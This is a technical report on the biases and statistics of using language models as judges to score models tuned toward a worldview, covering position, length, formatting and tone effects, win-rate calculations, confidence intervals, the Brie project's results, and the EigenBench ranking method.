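Presenting the answers in both orders exposes position bias but doesn't reduce it. In an appendix to *EigenBench*, Chang and colleagues tested whether a different judging procedure would reduce it. In their standard procedure, the judge reads each answer alongside the constitution in a separate call and writes a reflection on that answer. It then receives both answers and both reflections, and chooses between the answers.

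For comparison, the same five judges also judged the same scenarios in a single call, in which they saw both answers at once, reflected on them and chose one. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the judges could not declare ties. Chang and colleagues recorded how often a judge picked the answer shown first both times or the answer shown second both times. They also counted cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

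| Judge | First answer both times, single call | First answer both times, separate reflections | Second answer both times, single call | Second answer both times, separate reflections | Cycles, single call | Cycles, separate reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% | 2% | 40% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9% | 13% | 18% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
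| GPT-4.1 Nano | 42% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 17% | 4% | 2% | 7% | 3% |

Averaged over the five judges, answer order decided the verdict on 21% of pairs, down from 32%, and the share of cycles fell from 9% to 4%. Every judge improved overall, although GPT-4o Mini went from mostly favouring the second answer to mostly favouring the first.

The experiment does not show that reflection itself helps, because the judges reflected in both versions. The gain came from considering each answer alone, or perhaps just from the extra model calls. The judges were also small, older models, and they could not declare a tie, which probably raised all the rates. Answer order still decided about a fifth of the pairs, so Chang and colleagues kept checking each pair in both orders.

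A consistent judge can still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the more solemn answer would show no position bias and no preference cycles, but a tuned model with solemn prose would win every time.

Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16%, and they concluded that judges had been changing their standards from pair to pair. In a worldview test, the value statement should provide a fixed standard, but a judge could easily apply a short one such as "Keep things in use" differently each time.

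### Longer answers

Not all judges prefer longer answers. Soumik tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, on average about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that ignores padding should score 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off and was incomplete.

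Newer judges seem to penalize padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, the five models from 2026 changed 10 to 19 of 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. When they padded the worse answer, the same models changed at most 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, tended to favor padded answers. Here too, the prompt had told the judges not to let length influence them.

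So whether longer answers help or hurt a model depends on the panel. If the repair model learned from long essays and now writes long answers, it may gain votes from Llama 3.3 70B and lose votes from Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester should publish the average length of each model's answers, and each judge's verdicts split by whether the tuned model's answer was longer or shorter.

### Length-controlled win rates

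Researchers can also correct for length statistically, to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. Soumik attributes this correction to Dubois and colleagues, who introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024.

A simple version fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

Here p is the probability that the tuned model wins, and d is how much longer its answer is than the starting model's, in hundreds of words. The coefficient b measures the effect of length on the judge, and a measures the preference that remains when the lengths are equal. Suppose the tuned model's answers are all about 100 words longer or shorter than the starting model's, and the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. When the tuned answer is 100 words longer, the right-hand side is 1.1, which gives a 75% chance of winning. At equal length it is 0.6, which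 gives a length-controlled win rate of about 65%.

The regression can correct for length only if the difference in length varies between pairs. If every tuned answer is 100 words longer, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. A panel also needs a separate length coefficient b for each judge, since one judge may reward length while another penalises it.

Correcting for length can also remove real differences between answers. Advice to repair a washing machine may need more words than advice to buy a new one, because the owner has to find a repairer, get a second quote and ask about spare parts. Those extra words help the answer fit the value statement, but a regression on length discounts them as if they were padding. It is therefore best to report both the raw and the corrected win rates.

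### Formatting, tone and substance

Layout can matter more than length. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bullet points. On the same kind of scale, where 0 is neutral, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

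This bias could work against a tuned model, because chat models often use bullet points and training on essays may make this less common. A script can strip the formatting from both answers before the judges see them, without changing any words.

Tone is harder to separate from content. In the best-known study of the problem, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. Most of the models they tested were versions of Llama 3 8B with different further training. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, then calculated how closely each followed the overall score.

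Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The high correlation for style may not mean that style determined the overall score, because each judge gave both scores together, and a judge that liked an answer for other reasons may have rated its style highly too.

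Their rewriting experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed. They took the answers of the highest-scoring model, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o Mini judge them again. Making the answers repetitive and bland lowered the model's score by 8%, changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A judge of general quality has good reason to penalize sarcasm, but such a small penalty for false statements is harder to justify. If a judge of values gave as little weight to changes in content, it could overlook a sentence that reverses the answer's stance.

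Feuer and colleagues also checked whether judges' preferences agree with other measures of quality. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two benchmarks with known right answers. Those two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. The researchers then combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and compared three models before and after further training on preferences between answers. The largest gain in the score given by a judge was from 18.0 to 40.8. That model's knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9.

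They concluded that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. The three comparisons support this well for knowledge, since judges scored every model higher after the extra training even though its knowledge had declined. The evidence is weaker for safety, because all three safety scores rose, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. The judges were right about the direction, even if their scores greatly exaggerated some of the gains.

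All of these judges date from 2023 and 2024, but tone still affects the verdicts of newer models. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other, and rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. For the judges from 2026, the new tone changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, about as many as for GPT-4o (30) and more than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (17). A panel would offer little protection, because some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none.

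These numbers may not carry over to a test of values. The effect could be smaller there, because an emotional rewrite may also make a mathematical explanation less clear, which is a fair reason to mark it down. It could also be larger, because every question had a reference answer, and Lukassen and colleagues suspect that tone and style may matter more when there is none.

### When tuning changes the voice

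Style is a particular problem for worldview tests because a worldview usually comes with a way of writing. A model trained on essays in praise of mending may pick up their warm tone, long sentences and frequent use of words such as "care" and "patience". If the value statement uses the same vocabulary, a judge can easily mistake similar wording for a similar position. The celestial spheres in De Bernardis's experiment posed the same risk.

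The new voice will not always help the tuned model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence from Wataoka and colleagues that judges may favour text whose next words they find easy to predict. If so, old-fashioned or unusual prose would lose the tuned model votes. But in *BIASSCOPE* (2026), Lai, Ou and colleagues ran an automated search for judge biases and found a tendency to overrate new or unusual information, which could favour the tuned model. They searched mostly small open models and checked the biases on questions with right answers, so it is unclear how strong this tendency would be in a panel of current models.

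A model tuned on scripture may cite it to support its advice, which could also affect the verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the better of two answers, judges from 2026 changed 26 to 35 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, mostly against the answer with the citation. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so these changes may have been good judgment. Even so, a habit of quoting sources can affect the win rate whether or not the sources support the target values.

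A tester can check whether a judge recognizes the tuned model by its style. The tester first shows the judge a few correctly labeled answers from each model, then asks which model wrote which answer in new pairs. The questions should be unrelated to the worldview, because otherwise the judge could identify the models by the advice they give. If the judge can tell the models apart from answers on a topic such as cooking, the comparison isn't really blind.

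Judges can recognise a model's voice without rewarding it, so the panel should also judge which recipe better fits the value statement. Neither should fit better unless one of them mentions mending. If the tuned model still wins 65% of the comparisons, the judges are probably giving it credit for its prose.

Another test sets voice and stance against each other. The tester has a model rewrite the repair advice in the starting model's plain style, and the advice to buy new in the tuned model's style. A judge that follows the value statement should still choose repair. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used a similar design with 600 scientific ideas, each in 15 versions. They had a judge score every version separately and compared strong ideas in plain language with weak ideas in grand or overconfident language. The strong idea scored higher in only 55% of pairs.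 (Equal scores counted as failures, so this is not quite as bad as guessing.)

Ji and colleagues then added a helper model that identified the style of each text and told the judge not to reward it. The strong idea now won 90% of the time. The judge had become much better at recognising weak ideas, but style still influenced its scores almost as much as before, with the average effect falling only from 0.566 to 0.501. A warning about style in the judge's prompt is worth trying, but it may not solve the problem.

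### Rewriting both answers in a neutral style

The most direct way to remove differences in voice is to have another model paraphrase both answers before the panel sees them. This model should receive one answer at a time, without the value statement or the name of the model that wrote it. The tester might instruct it to use plain prose of similar length, with no headings or figures of speech, and to keep every recommendation, reason and reservation. The panel then judges both the original and paraphrased pairs, so the tester can compare the two win rates.

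If the tuned model wins 75% of the original comparisons and 73% of the rewritten ones, its voice contributed little. A fall to 58% is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may have removed part of the worldview along with the voice. For example, the tuned model might write, "You owe it to whoever would have to mine the metal for a new machine to try a second repairer first." A neutral version might read, "Consider getting a second repair quote," which keeps the recommendation but omits the obligation and the reason for it.

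A paraphrase can also add content. Chat models tend to write balanced advice, so one that rewrites a firm answer may insert a sentence about the convenience of buying new, even when it is carefully instructed. Lukassen and colleagues warn that GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites in their own data may have changed more than the property under test. The tester should therefore have people compare a sample of the originals with their paraphrases to check that the advice, the reasons and the strength of conviction are unchanged.

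Neutral paraphrase is the wrong test for some value statements. For example, one criterion in the kindness constitution of *EigenBench* favours the response that seems "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". A judge can only assess that from the answer's tone towards the user, which a neutral paraphrase removes.

A comparison with the model tuned on neutral essays avoids the damage from paraphrasing, since the judges read both models' original answers, but it requires a second round of training. It can also help explain why a win rate falls after paraphrasing. If the repair model's win rate drops to 58% but it still wins 74% of its comparisons with the model tuned on neutral essays, the paraphrase has probably removed some of the values expressed in its answers.

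## From verdicts to a win rate

A panel that reads 57 pairs of answers returns a few hundred verdicts, which the tester has to turn into one percentage. Even when everyone accepts the verdicts, the conclusion can change depending on how the tester treats ties, combines the judges' verdicts or calculates the margin of error.

### Ties

If the tuned model wins W comparisons, loses L and ties T, its win rate is

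win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

Some testers drop ties and divide W by W + L instead. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a public leaderboard, calculates its head-to-head figures this way. A tuned model with 6 wins, 2 losses and 92 ties has a win rate of 52% if ties count as half and 75% if they are dropped, although the judges could hardly tell it from the starting model. Counting ties as half also keeps the expected win rate the same if a judge that sees no difference guesses instead of declaring a tie, because the guesses split about evenly. If the tester drops ties, the same guesses pull the win rate towards 50%.

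A third measure is the net win rate, (W − L) / (W + L + T), which is 0 for two equally matched models.

Current judges vary widely in how often they declare ties. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) tested instructions for AI companions (chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners) on when to mention something the user had told them earlier. Five models answered 80 scenarios twice, once with the full instructions and once with a brief version, which made 400 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each judged every pair blind, and could declare a tie by replying that they could not distinguish the answers. The first row of the table gives the counts for the full instructions, and the other rows are calculated from it.

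| | GPT-6 Pro | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 146, 85, 169 | 203, 112, 85 |
| Share of ties | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Wins as a share of all pairs | 36.5% | 50.8% |
| Net win rate | +15.3% | +22.8% |
| Win rate, ties as half | 57.6% | 61.4% |
| Win rate, ties dropped | 63.2% | 64.4% |

Fable 5.1 looks much more favourable to the instructions than GPT-6 Pro if only wins count, but almost exactly as favourable if ties are excluded. The judges differ mostly in how often they declare a tie. Both declared a tie on 72 pairs, which is most of Fable 5.1's 85 ties. GPT-6 Pro declared a tie on another 97 pairs where Fable 5.1 picked a winner.

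The two judges also disagreed often, despite their similar figures in the last row. On the 218 pairs where both picked a winner, they picked different winners 32% of the time, and their kappa over all three possible verdicts was only 0.34. A tester should publish each judge's wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply whichever formula they prefer.

### Averaging the judges or taking a majority vote

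The first example in this report had twelve verdicts on four questions and a win rate of 75%. Suppose the verdicts on the tuned model were these:

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Win | Win | Win | 100% | Win |
| Toaster | Win | Win | Win | 100% | Win |
| Bicycle | Win | Tie | Tie | 67% | Tie |
| Shoes | Win | Loss | Loss | 33% | Loss |
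| **Win rate** | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% |

A majority vote protects the result against one eccentric judge. Judge 1 picks the tuned model every time, which raises the average by 12.5 points but doesn't change the majority vote, because the other two judges outvote it.

A majority vote can also exaggerate a weak preference that all the judges share. If three judges each independently have a 65% chance of picking the tuned model on each question, averaging their votes gives a win rate of about 65%, but the tuned model wins about 72% of the majority votes. Unlike the majority, the average distinguishes a 3–0 vote from a 2–1 vote. With an even number of judges, the tester also needs a rule for ties.

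The two methods give similar results when judges mostly agree. *Brie v2 7B* reports both for a larger model tuned on the same philosophy texts as Brie Llama 3B. Four judges gave it an average win rate of 86.3%. More judges preferred the tuned model than the starting model on 49 of 57 prompts (86.0%), and on 39 of them the vote was unanimous.

An average win rate can depend on how verdicts without a winner are counted. closestfriend's project page, *BRIE*, gives 85.5% for that model instead of 86.3%, probably because GPT-5 named no winner in two verdicts. The model's page lists GPT-5 at 87.3%, which matches 48 wins out of 55 but no whole number of wins out of 57. Dividing the 48 wins by all 57 prompts gives 84.2%, which brings the average of the four judges to 85.5%. The difference doesn't matter here, but it would if a judge declared ties on 42% of the pairs.

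### An interval for one judge

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of questions the tester could have asked. The aim is to estimate the win rate over that collection. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would produce an interval containing the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed win rate and n the number of questions. It works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The textbook interval and the bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by drawing repeated samples from the data, both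 contained it less often than they should. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one contained it about as often as intended.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is the one that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

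(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The textbook and Wilson intervals differ most when one model wins every comparison. In closestfriend's tests, the tuned model won all five prompts in one category. The textbook interval for that result is 100% plus or minus zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

In the 2026 test of Brie Llama 3B, Google's Gemini 3 Pro preferred the tuned model on 32 of 57 prompts, or 56.1%. The formula gives (0.561 + 0.034 ± 0.133) / 1.067, an interval from about 43% to 68%. This includes 50%, so this judge's verdicts are consistent with chance. A fair coin lands heads at least 32 times in 57 tosses about one time in five. At the same win rate, the test would have needed about 255 prompts to exclude 50%.

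The Wilson formula assumes that every verdict is a win or a loss. Scores vary less when ties count as half a win, so with many ties the interval will be wider than necessary. Miller makes the same point about other fractional scores.

### Several verdicts on one question

Four judges and 57 questions produce 228 verdicts, but setting n to 228 would overstate the sample size, because the judges all read the same two answers to each question. If the tuned model happens to write an unusually good answer to one question, it will probably win all four verdicts, and the tester will have learned about only one question.

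The Brie tests show how strong this overlap can be. closestfriend, in *Brie Qwen 2.5 0.5B*, reports that GPT-4o preferred the tuned version of that very small model on 75.4% of 57 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 82.5%. If their verdicts had been independent, the two judges would have agreed on about 38 prompts. They agreed on 53. (How many independent judges a panel is really worth is a question in its own right.)

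Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. Here each question is a cluster, and the verdicts on it are the cluster's members:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

In this formula, n is the number of verdicts, s̄ is their average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different verdicts, s and s′, on the same question. If verdicts on a question tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If verdicts on the same question are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. For the twelve verdicts in the table of household repairs, the standard error rises from 11.5 to 14.2 percentage points, although four questions are far too few to trust either number.

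In real tests the correction can be large. When Miller applied it to MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

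Resampling by question achieves the same without a formula, and it also handles ties and missing verdicts. For a test with 57 questions, a script draws 57 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. It includes all the verdicts on each question drawn and calculates the win rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Guo and colleagues resampled their 80 scenarios in this way, keeping each scenario's pairs from all five models together. The net win rate of 15.3% from GPT-6 Pro had an interval of 7.0 to 23.8%, and the 22.8% from Fable 5.1 had one of 13.3 to 32.8%.

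Kaplan also resamples whole questions, each of which comes in six paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses existing statistical methods to calculate clustered intervals directly from the output of common testing tools.

Resampling does not make up for having too few questions, so a test with 20 questions is small even with ten judges. In a second set of simulations, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the data into 2 to 60 clusters of five. With few clusters, intervals from clustered standard errors missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that let the success rate vary between clusters had the right coverage for every number of clusters.

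Adding questions therefore helps more than adding judges. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (V + S/K) / n

In paired judging, V measures how much the tuned model's chance of winning differs between questions, S measures the random variation within a question, and K is the number of fresh pairs of answers that the models write for each question. In Miller's worked example V is 1/12 and S is 1/6, so going from one pair to two reduces the variance by a third, and no number of pairs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. An extra judge who reads the same answers helps less than a fresh pair, because it averages out differences between judges but not the randomness in what the models write. In Kaplan's measurements on two small models, most of the noise also came from the models' own variability rather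 than the judge, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

Kaplan has another easy check, which is to compare a model with itself. For a paired test, the starting model answers every question twice and the panel compares the two sets of answers. The win rate should be close to 50%. If it is 58%, then a tuned model's win rate of 58% is not evidence that tuning had any effect.

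### Brie Llama 3B before two panels

Brie Llama 3B is a small, self-published project by Hunter Karman (account name closestfriend). It closely follows the procedure in this report, including blind judges and random order. Karman ran the test in 2025, then gave exactly the same answers to newer judges in 2026. The table adds Wilson intervals to the published win rates.

| Panel | Judge | Prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
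|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 73.8% | 59–85% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 80.0% | 55–93% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 57 | 82.5% | 71–90% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 57 | 84.2% | 73–91% |
| 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 75.4% | 63–85% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | 58.9% | 46–71% |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | 57 | 68.4% | 56–79% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 56.1% | 43–68% |

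For 2025, closestfriend combined the two Claude judges into one figure of 75.4% and averaged that with the other two judges' figures, which gives 80.7%. The four judges in 2026 average 64.7%. Every judge preferred the tuned model, but the intervals for two of the 2026 judges include 50%.

The 2026 panel returned 227 verdicts, of which the tuned model won 147. If a tester treats all 227 as independent, the Wilson interval is 58 to 71%. That is about half the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval, but the extra precision is mostly not real. If the four judges always agreed, they would provide only 57 observations, and the interval would be 52 to 76%. Resampling by prompt would normally give a result between the two. Even the wider interval lies above 50%, though only slightly at its lower end, so the panel's preference for the tuned model holds under the cautious calculation.

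It may not hold up when the prompts are examined more closely. In *Brie Qwen 2.5 3B*, closestfriend breaks down the same set of 57 prompts for another model, and 22 of them are repeat runs or variations in sampling temperature (how random the model's writing is) and maximum answer length. The tuned Qwen model won 21 of these 22 comparisons and 27 of the other 35, so the extra runs raised its win rate from 77% to 84%. If these runs reuse prompts from elsewhere in the set, the tester should resample them together with the originals. In the worst case, the extra runs add no information and the cautious interval for Brie Llama widens to 48–78%.

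Another problem is that the two Claude judges of 2025 judged different prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 42 and Claude Opus 4 judged the other 15, so the gap between 73.8% and 80.0% could come from either the judges or the prompts. The gap was larger for the Qwen model, which got 95.2% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 42 prompts and 80.0% from Claude Opus 4 on 15. closestfriend attributes this larger gap to the judges emphasizing different criteria, but harder prompts in the smaller group would explain it equally well.

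The check on general ability also used a small group of prompts, 15 in all, on subjects such as coding and mathematics. Brie Llama won 9 and the Qwen version won 7, and closestfriend concludes that Llama's architecture preserves general ability better. But the difference is only two prompts, and the Wilson intervals, 36–80% and 25–70%, overlap.

closestfriend also found a bug that had reversed 56% of the results in the Qwen evaluation, by crediting wins to the wrong model, and corrected it before publishing the figures. Any script that shuffles answers and later restores the names can go wrong like this. A tester can catch the error by planting a few pairs with an obvious winner and checking who gets the credit.

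### What the Brie judges assessed

The judges scored creativity, coherence, depth, engagement and writing quality, and received no value statement. A win means that the judge rated the tuned model's piece of philosophical or creative prose as the better one. It does not show that the tuned model holds any particular worldview.

In closestfriend's published example, the prompt is for a piece about being alone in nature. The starting model describes the forest as "a tapestry of sounds, sights, and sensations", and the tuned model describes trees "looming above me like sentinels guarding ancient secrets". Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second for its creativity and depth. Neither passage contains a position that a judge could compare with a set of beliefs.

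closestfriend does not claim to measure a worldview, and describes the aim in *Brie v2 7B* as moving the model's register, meaning its manner of writing. But a reader who saw only the win rate could easily take it for evidence about beliefs. Since the answers are frozen, a third panel could judge them against a written value statement at little cost. Many prompts would probably produce ties, and the number of ties would itself show how much of the test concerned values.

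### Why the win rate fell

closestfriend attributes the fall from 80.7% to 64.7% to tougher judges. The answers had not changed, so the cause must lie in the judging. Luck in the choice of prompts is not an explanation either, because both panels used the same ones.

Here, calling the newer judges "tougher" can only mean that they chose the tuned model less often, which is the result that needs explaining. A strict examiner can give every essay a lower mark, but these judges have to pick a winner, so being equally strict with both answers does not change the win rate.

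Part of the fall comes from the change in judges. Google's judge changed from Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, to Pro, a large one, and its figure fell by 28 points. OpenAI's fell by 14. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure was 75.4%, the same as the combined figure for the two Claude judges of 2025, so not every newer judge gave a lower one. Giving each company equal weight would lower the 2026 average slightly, to 63.9%, so the extra Claude judge in 2026 did not cause the fall.

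Position bias probably isn't responsible either. It tends to be stronger in older judges, so with random order it would have lowered the 2025 figures rather than raised them.

A change in which style the judges favour seems more likely. Judges from 2025 may have favoured ornate, metaphorical prose that newer models rate as hackneyed. closestfriend also wrote the training text with help from Claude and ChatGPT, which may have suited some judges, although both panels included models from those families. Alternatively, the newer judges may have barely distinguished between the answers and chosen more or less at random, which would also move the win rate towards 50%.

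Judging the frozen answers again would test these last two explanations. Each judge from 2026 could judge every pair several times in both orders. If it rejects the same tuned answers every time, its preferences differ from those of the older judges. If its verdicts change from one run to the next, it has no clear preference.

Chance in the judging probably does not explain the whole fall. The project page reports that the average also fell for the two other models that both panels judged, from 93.0% to 78.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 93.0% to 85.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The three falls are not independent evidence, because the prompts and most of the judges were the same. On the page for the smaller Qwen model, closestfriend draws a more careful conclusion than "tougher judges": verdicts vary between generations of judges even on identical answers, and this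 applies to any evaluation with a single round of judging.

Win rates from different panels are therefore not comparable. Brie Llama's 80.7% from 2025 looks slightly better than the smaller Qwen model's 78.9% from 2026, but when the same four judges assessed both in 2026, the Qwen model was 14 points ahead.

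## How EigenBench scores models against a written value system

A simple win rate weights every judge equally, even if some apply the value statement better than others. In *EigenBench*, a population of models answers the questions and judges one another's answers, and models whose answers fit the value statement better get more weight as judges. The output is a score for every model in the population rather than a win rate for one pair.

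Chang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their inspiration was a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. To resolve the apparent circularity, Aaronson, quoted in *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality*, suggests giving everyone equal credit at first and then updating it in rounds, so that cooperating with someone of high standing earns more credit. Search engines have ranked web pages in a similar way, by giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

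### From a question to a verdict

The tester supplies a value statement, a set of questions and at least two models. Chang and colleagues wrote value statements for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, with eight to twelve criteria each, and took most of their questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit.

For each question, a script draws two models to answer and one to judge. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the question was how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 answered that extinction isn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, judging by a criterion about compassion and goodwill, chose Grok 4's answer because it acknowledged human resilience.

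The comparison is double-blind. The judge writes a separate reflection on each answer, then returns a win, a loss or a tie on each criterion. Each pair of answers is judged in both orders. One comparison takes five model calls: two for the answers, two for the reflections and one for the verdict. The script can select a model to judge its own answer.

### Turning verdicts into strengths

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to rank contestants from paired comparisons. It gives each contestant a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A contestant with strength 4 has an 80% chance of beating one with strength 1. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

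EigenBench uses an extension by Davidson that allows ties. When judge i compares models j and k, the probabilities are

P(j wins) = s_ij / Z

P(k wins) = s_ik / Z

P(tie) = λ_i × √(s_ij × s_ik) / Z

Here s_ij is the strength of model j according to judge i, λ_i is how readily the judge declares ties, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The square root makes ties most likely when the strengths are close. With strengths of 4 and 1 and λ = 2, the numerators are 4, 1 and 4, so the stronger model wins 44% of the time, loses 11% and ties 44%.

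The strengths differ between judges because judges may read the same value statement differently. EigenBench describes each answering model by a short list of numbers, its disposition v_j, and each judge by a list of the same length, its lens u_i. The strength of model j for judge i is s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j), found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products and taking the exponential. If the first number stood for repair and the second for thrift, a judge with the lens (1, 0) would reward only repair. In practice the numbers have no labels, so the tester has to work out what they mean.

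Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, who answered and judged under the kindness statement. Martin Luther King's persona ranked as the kindest, and Lenin's and Nietzsche's as the least kind. The lenses ranged from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to Pope Francis, so the personas interpreted kindness in systematically different ways. In a larger run with 37 ordinary models, predictions of unseen verdicts kept improving until the lists had about 30 numbers. Those models apparently differed in what they took kindness to be, as well as in how accurately they recognised it.

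### A trust matrix worked by hand

Next, EigenBench calculates how much each judge trusts each model. Imagine that a judge reads every model's answer to a question and picks the best one, choosing at random if two tie for first place. The trust T_ij is the probability that judge i picks model j:

T_ij = w_ij / (w_i1 + w_i2 + … + w_iN)

w_ij = s_ij + ½ × λ_i × (the sum of √(s_ij × s_ik) over every other model k)

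The first term of w_ij stands for outright wins, and the second gives model j half of every tie.

Suppose the population is the starting model, the tuned repair model and an unrelated chat model. As a judge, the starting model has λ = 2 and assigns strengths of 1 to itself, 4 to the tuned model and 1 to the unrelated model. The tuned model's weight is 4 + ½ × 2 × (2 + 2) = 8, and each of the others gets 1 + ½ × 2 × (2 + 1) = 4. Dividing each weight by the total of 16 gives the top row of this table. All the rows are invented for this example.

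| Judge | Trust in starting model | Trust in tuned model | Trust in unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tuned model | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A model's score t_j is the weighted average of its column, and the weights are the judges' own scores:

t_j = t_1 × T_1j + t_2 × T_2j + … + t_N × T_Nj

The solution starts with a weight of one third for each judge, which gives column averages of 0.217, 0.467 and 0.317. Using these as the new weights gives averages of 0.203, 0.491 and 0.306, and after a few more rounds they settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. For the tuned model, 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.5, which matches its score. These scores are the leading left eigenvector of the matrix, a list of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by the matrix.

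Finally, EigenBench converts the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t_j)

A model with an average share of the trust gets 1500. In the example, the starting model gets 1411, the tuned model 1570 and the unrelated model 1482. If all three judges had kept equal weights, the scores would have been 1425, 1558 and 1491. The unequal weights widened the tuned model's lead over the starting model from 133 points to 159, partly because the tuned model gained weight as a judge and assigns the most trust to its own answers.

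### Rankings on kindness and conservatism

For their main results, Chang and colleagues used eight models from eight developers. They collected about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 Reddit questions for each value statement. They also asked every model to rate its own agreement with the criteria from 1 to 7.

| Model | Kindness, Elo | Kindness, self-rating | Conservatism, Elo | Conservatism, self-rating |
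|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 7.00 | 1505 | 5.80 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 7.00 | 1452 | 6.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 6.13 | 1520 | 4.80 |
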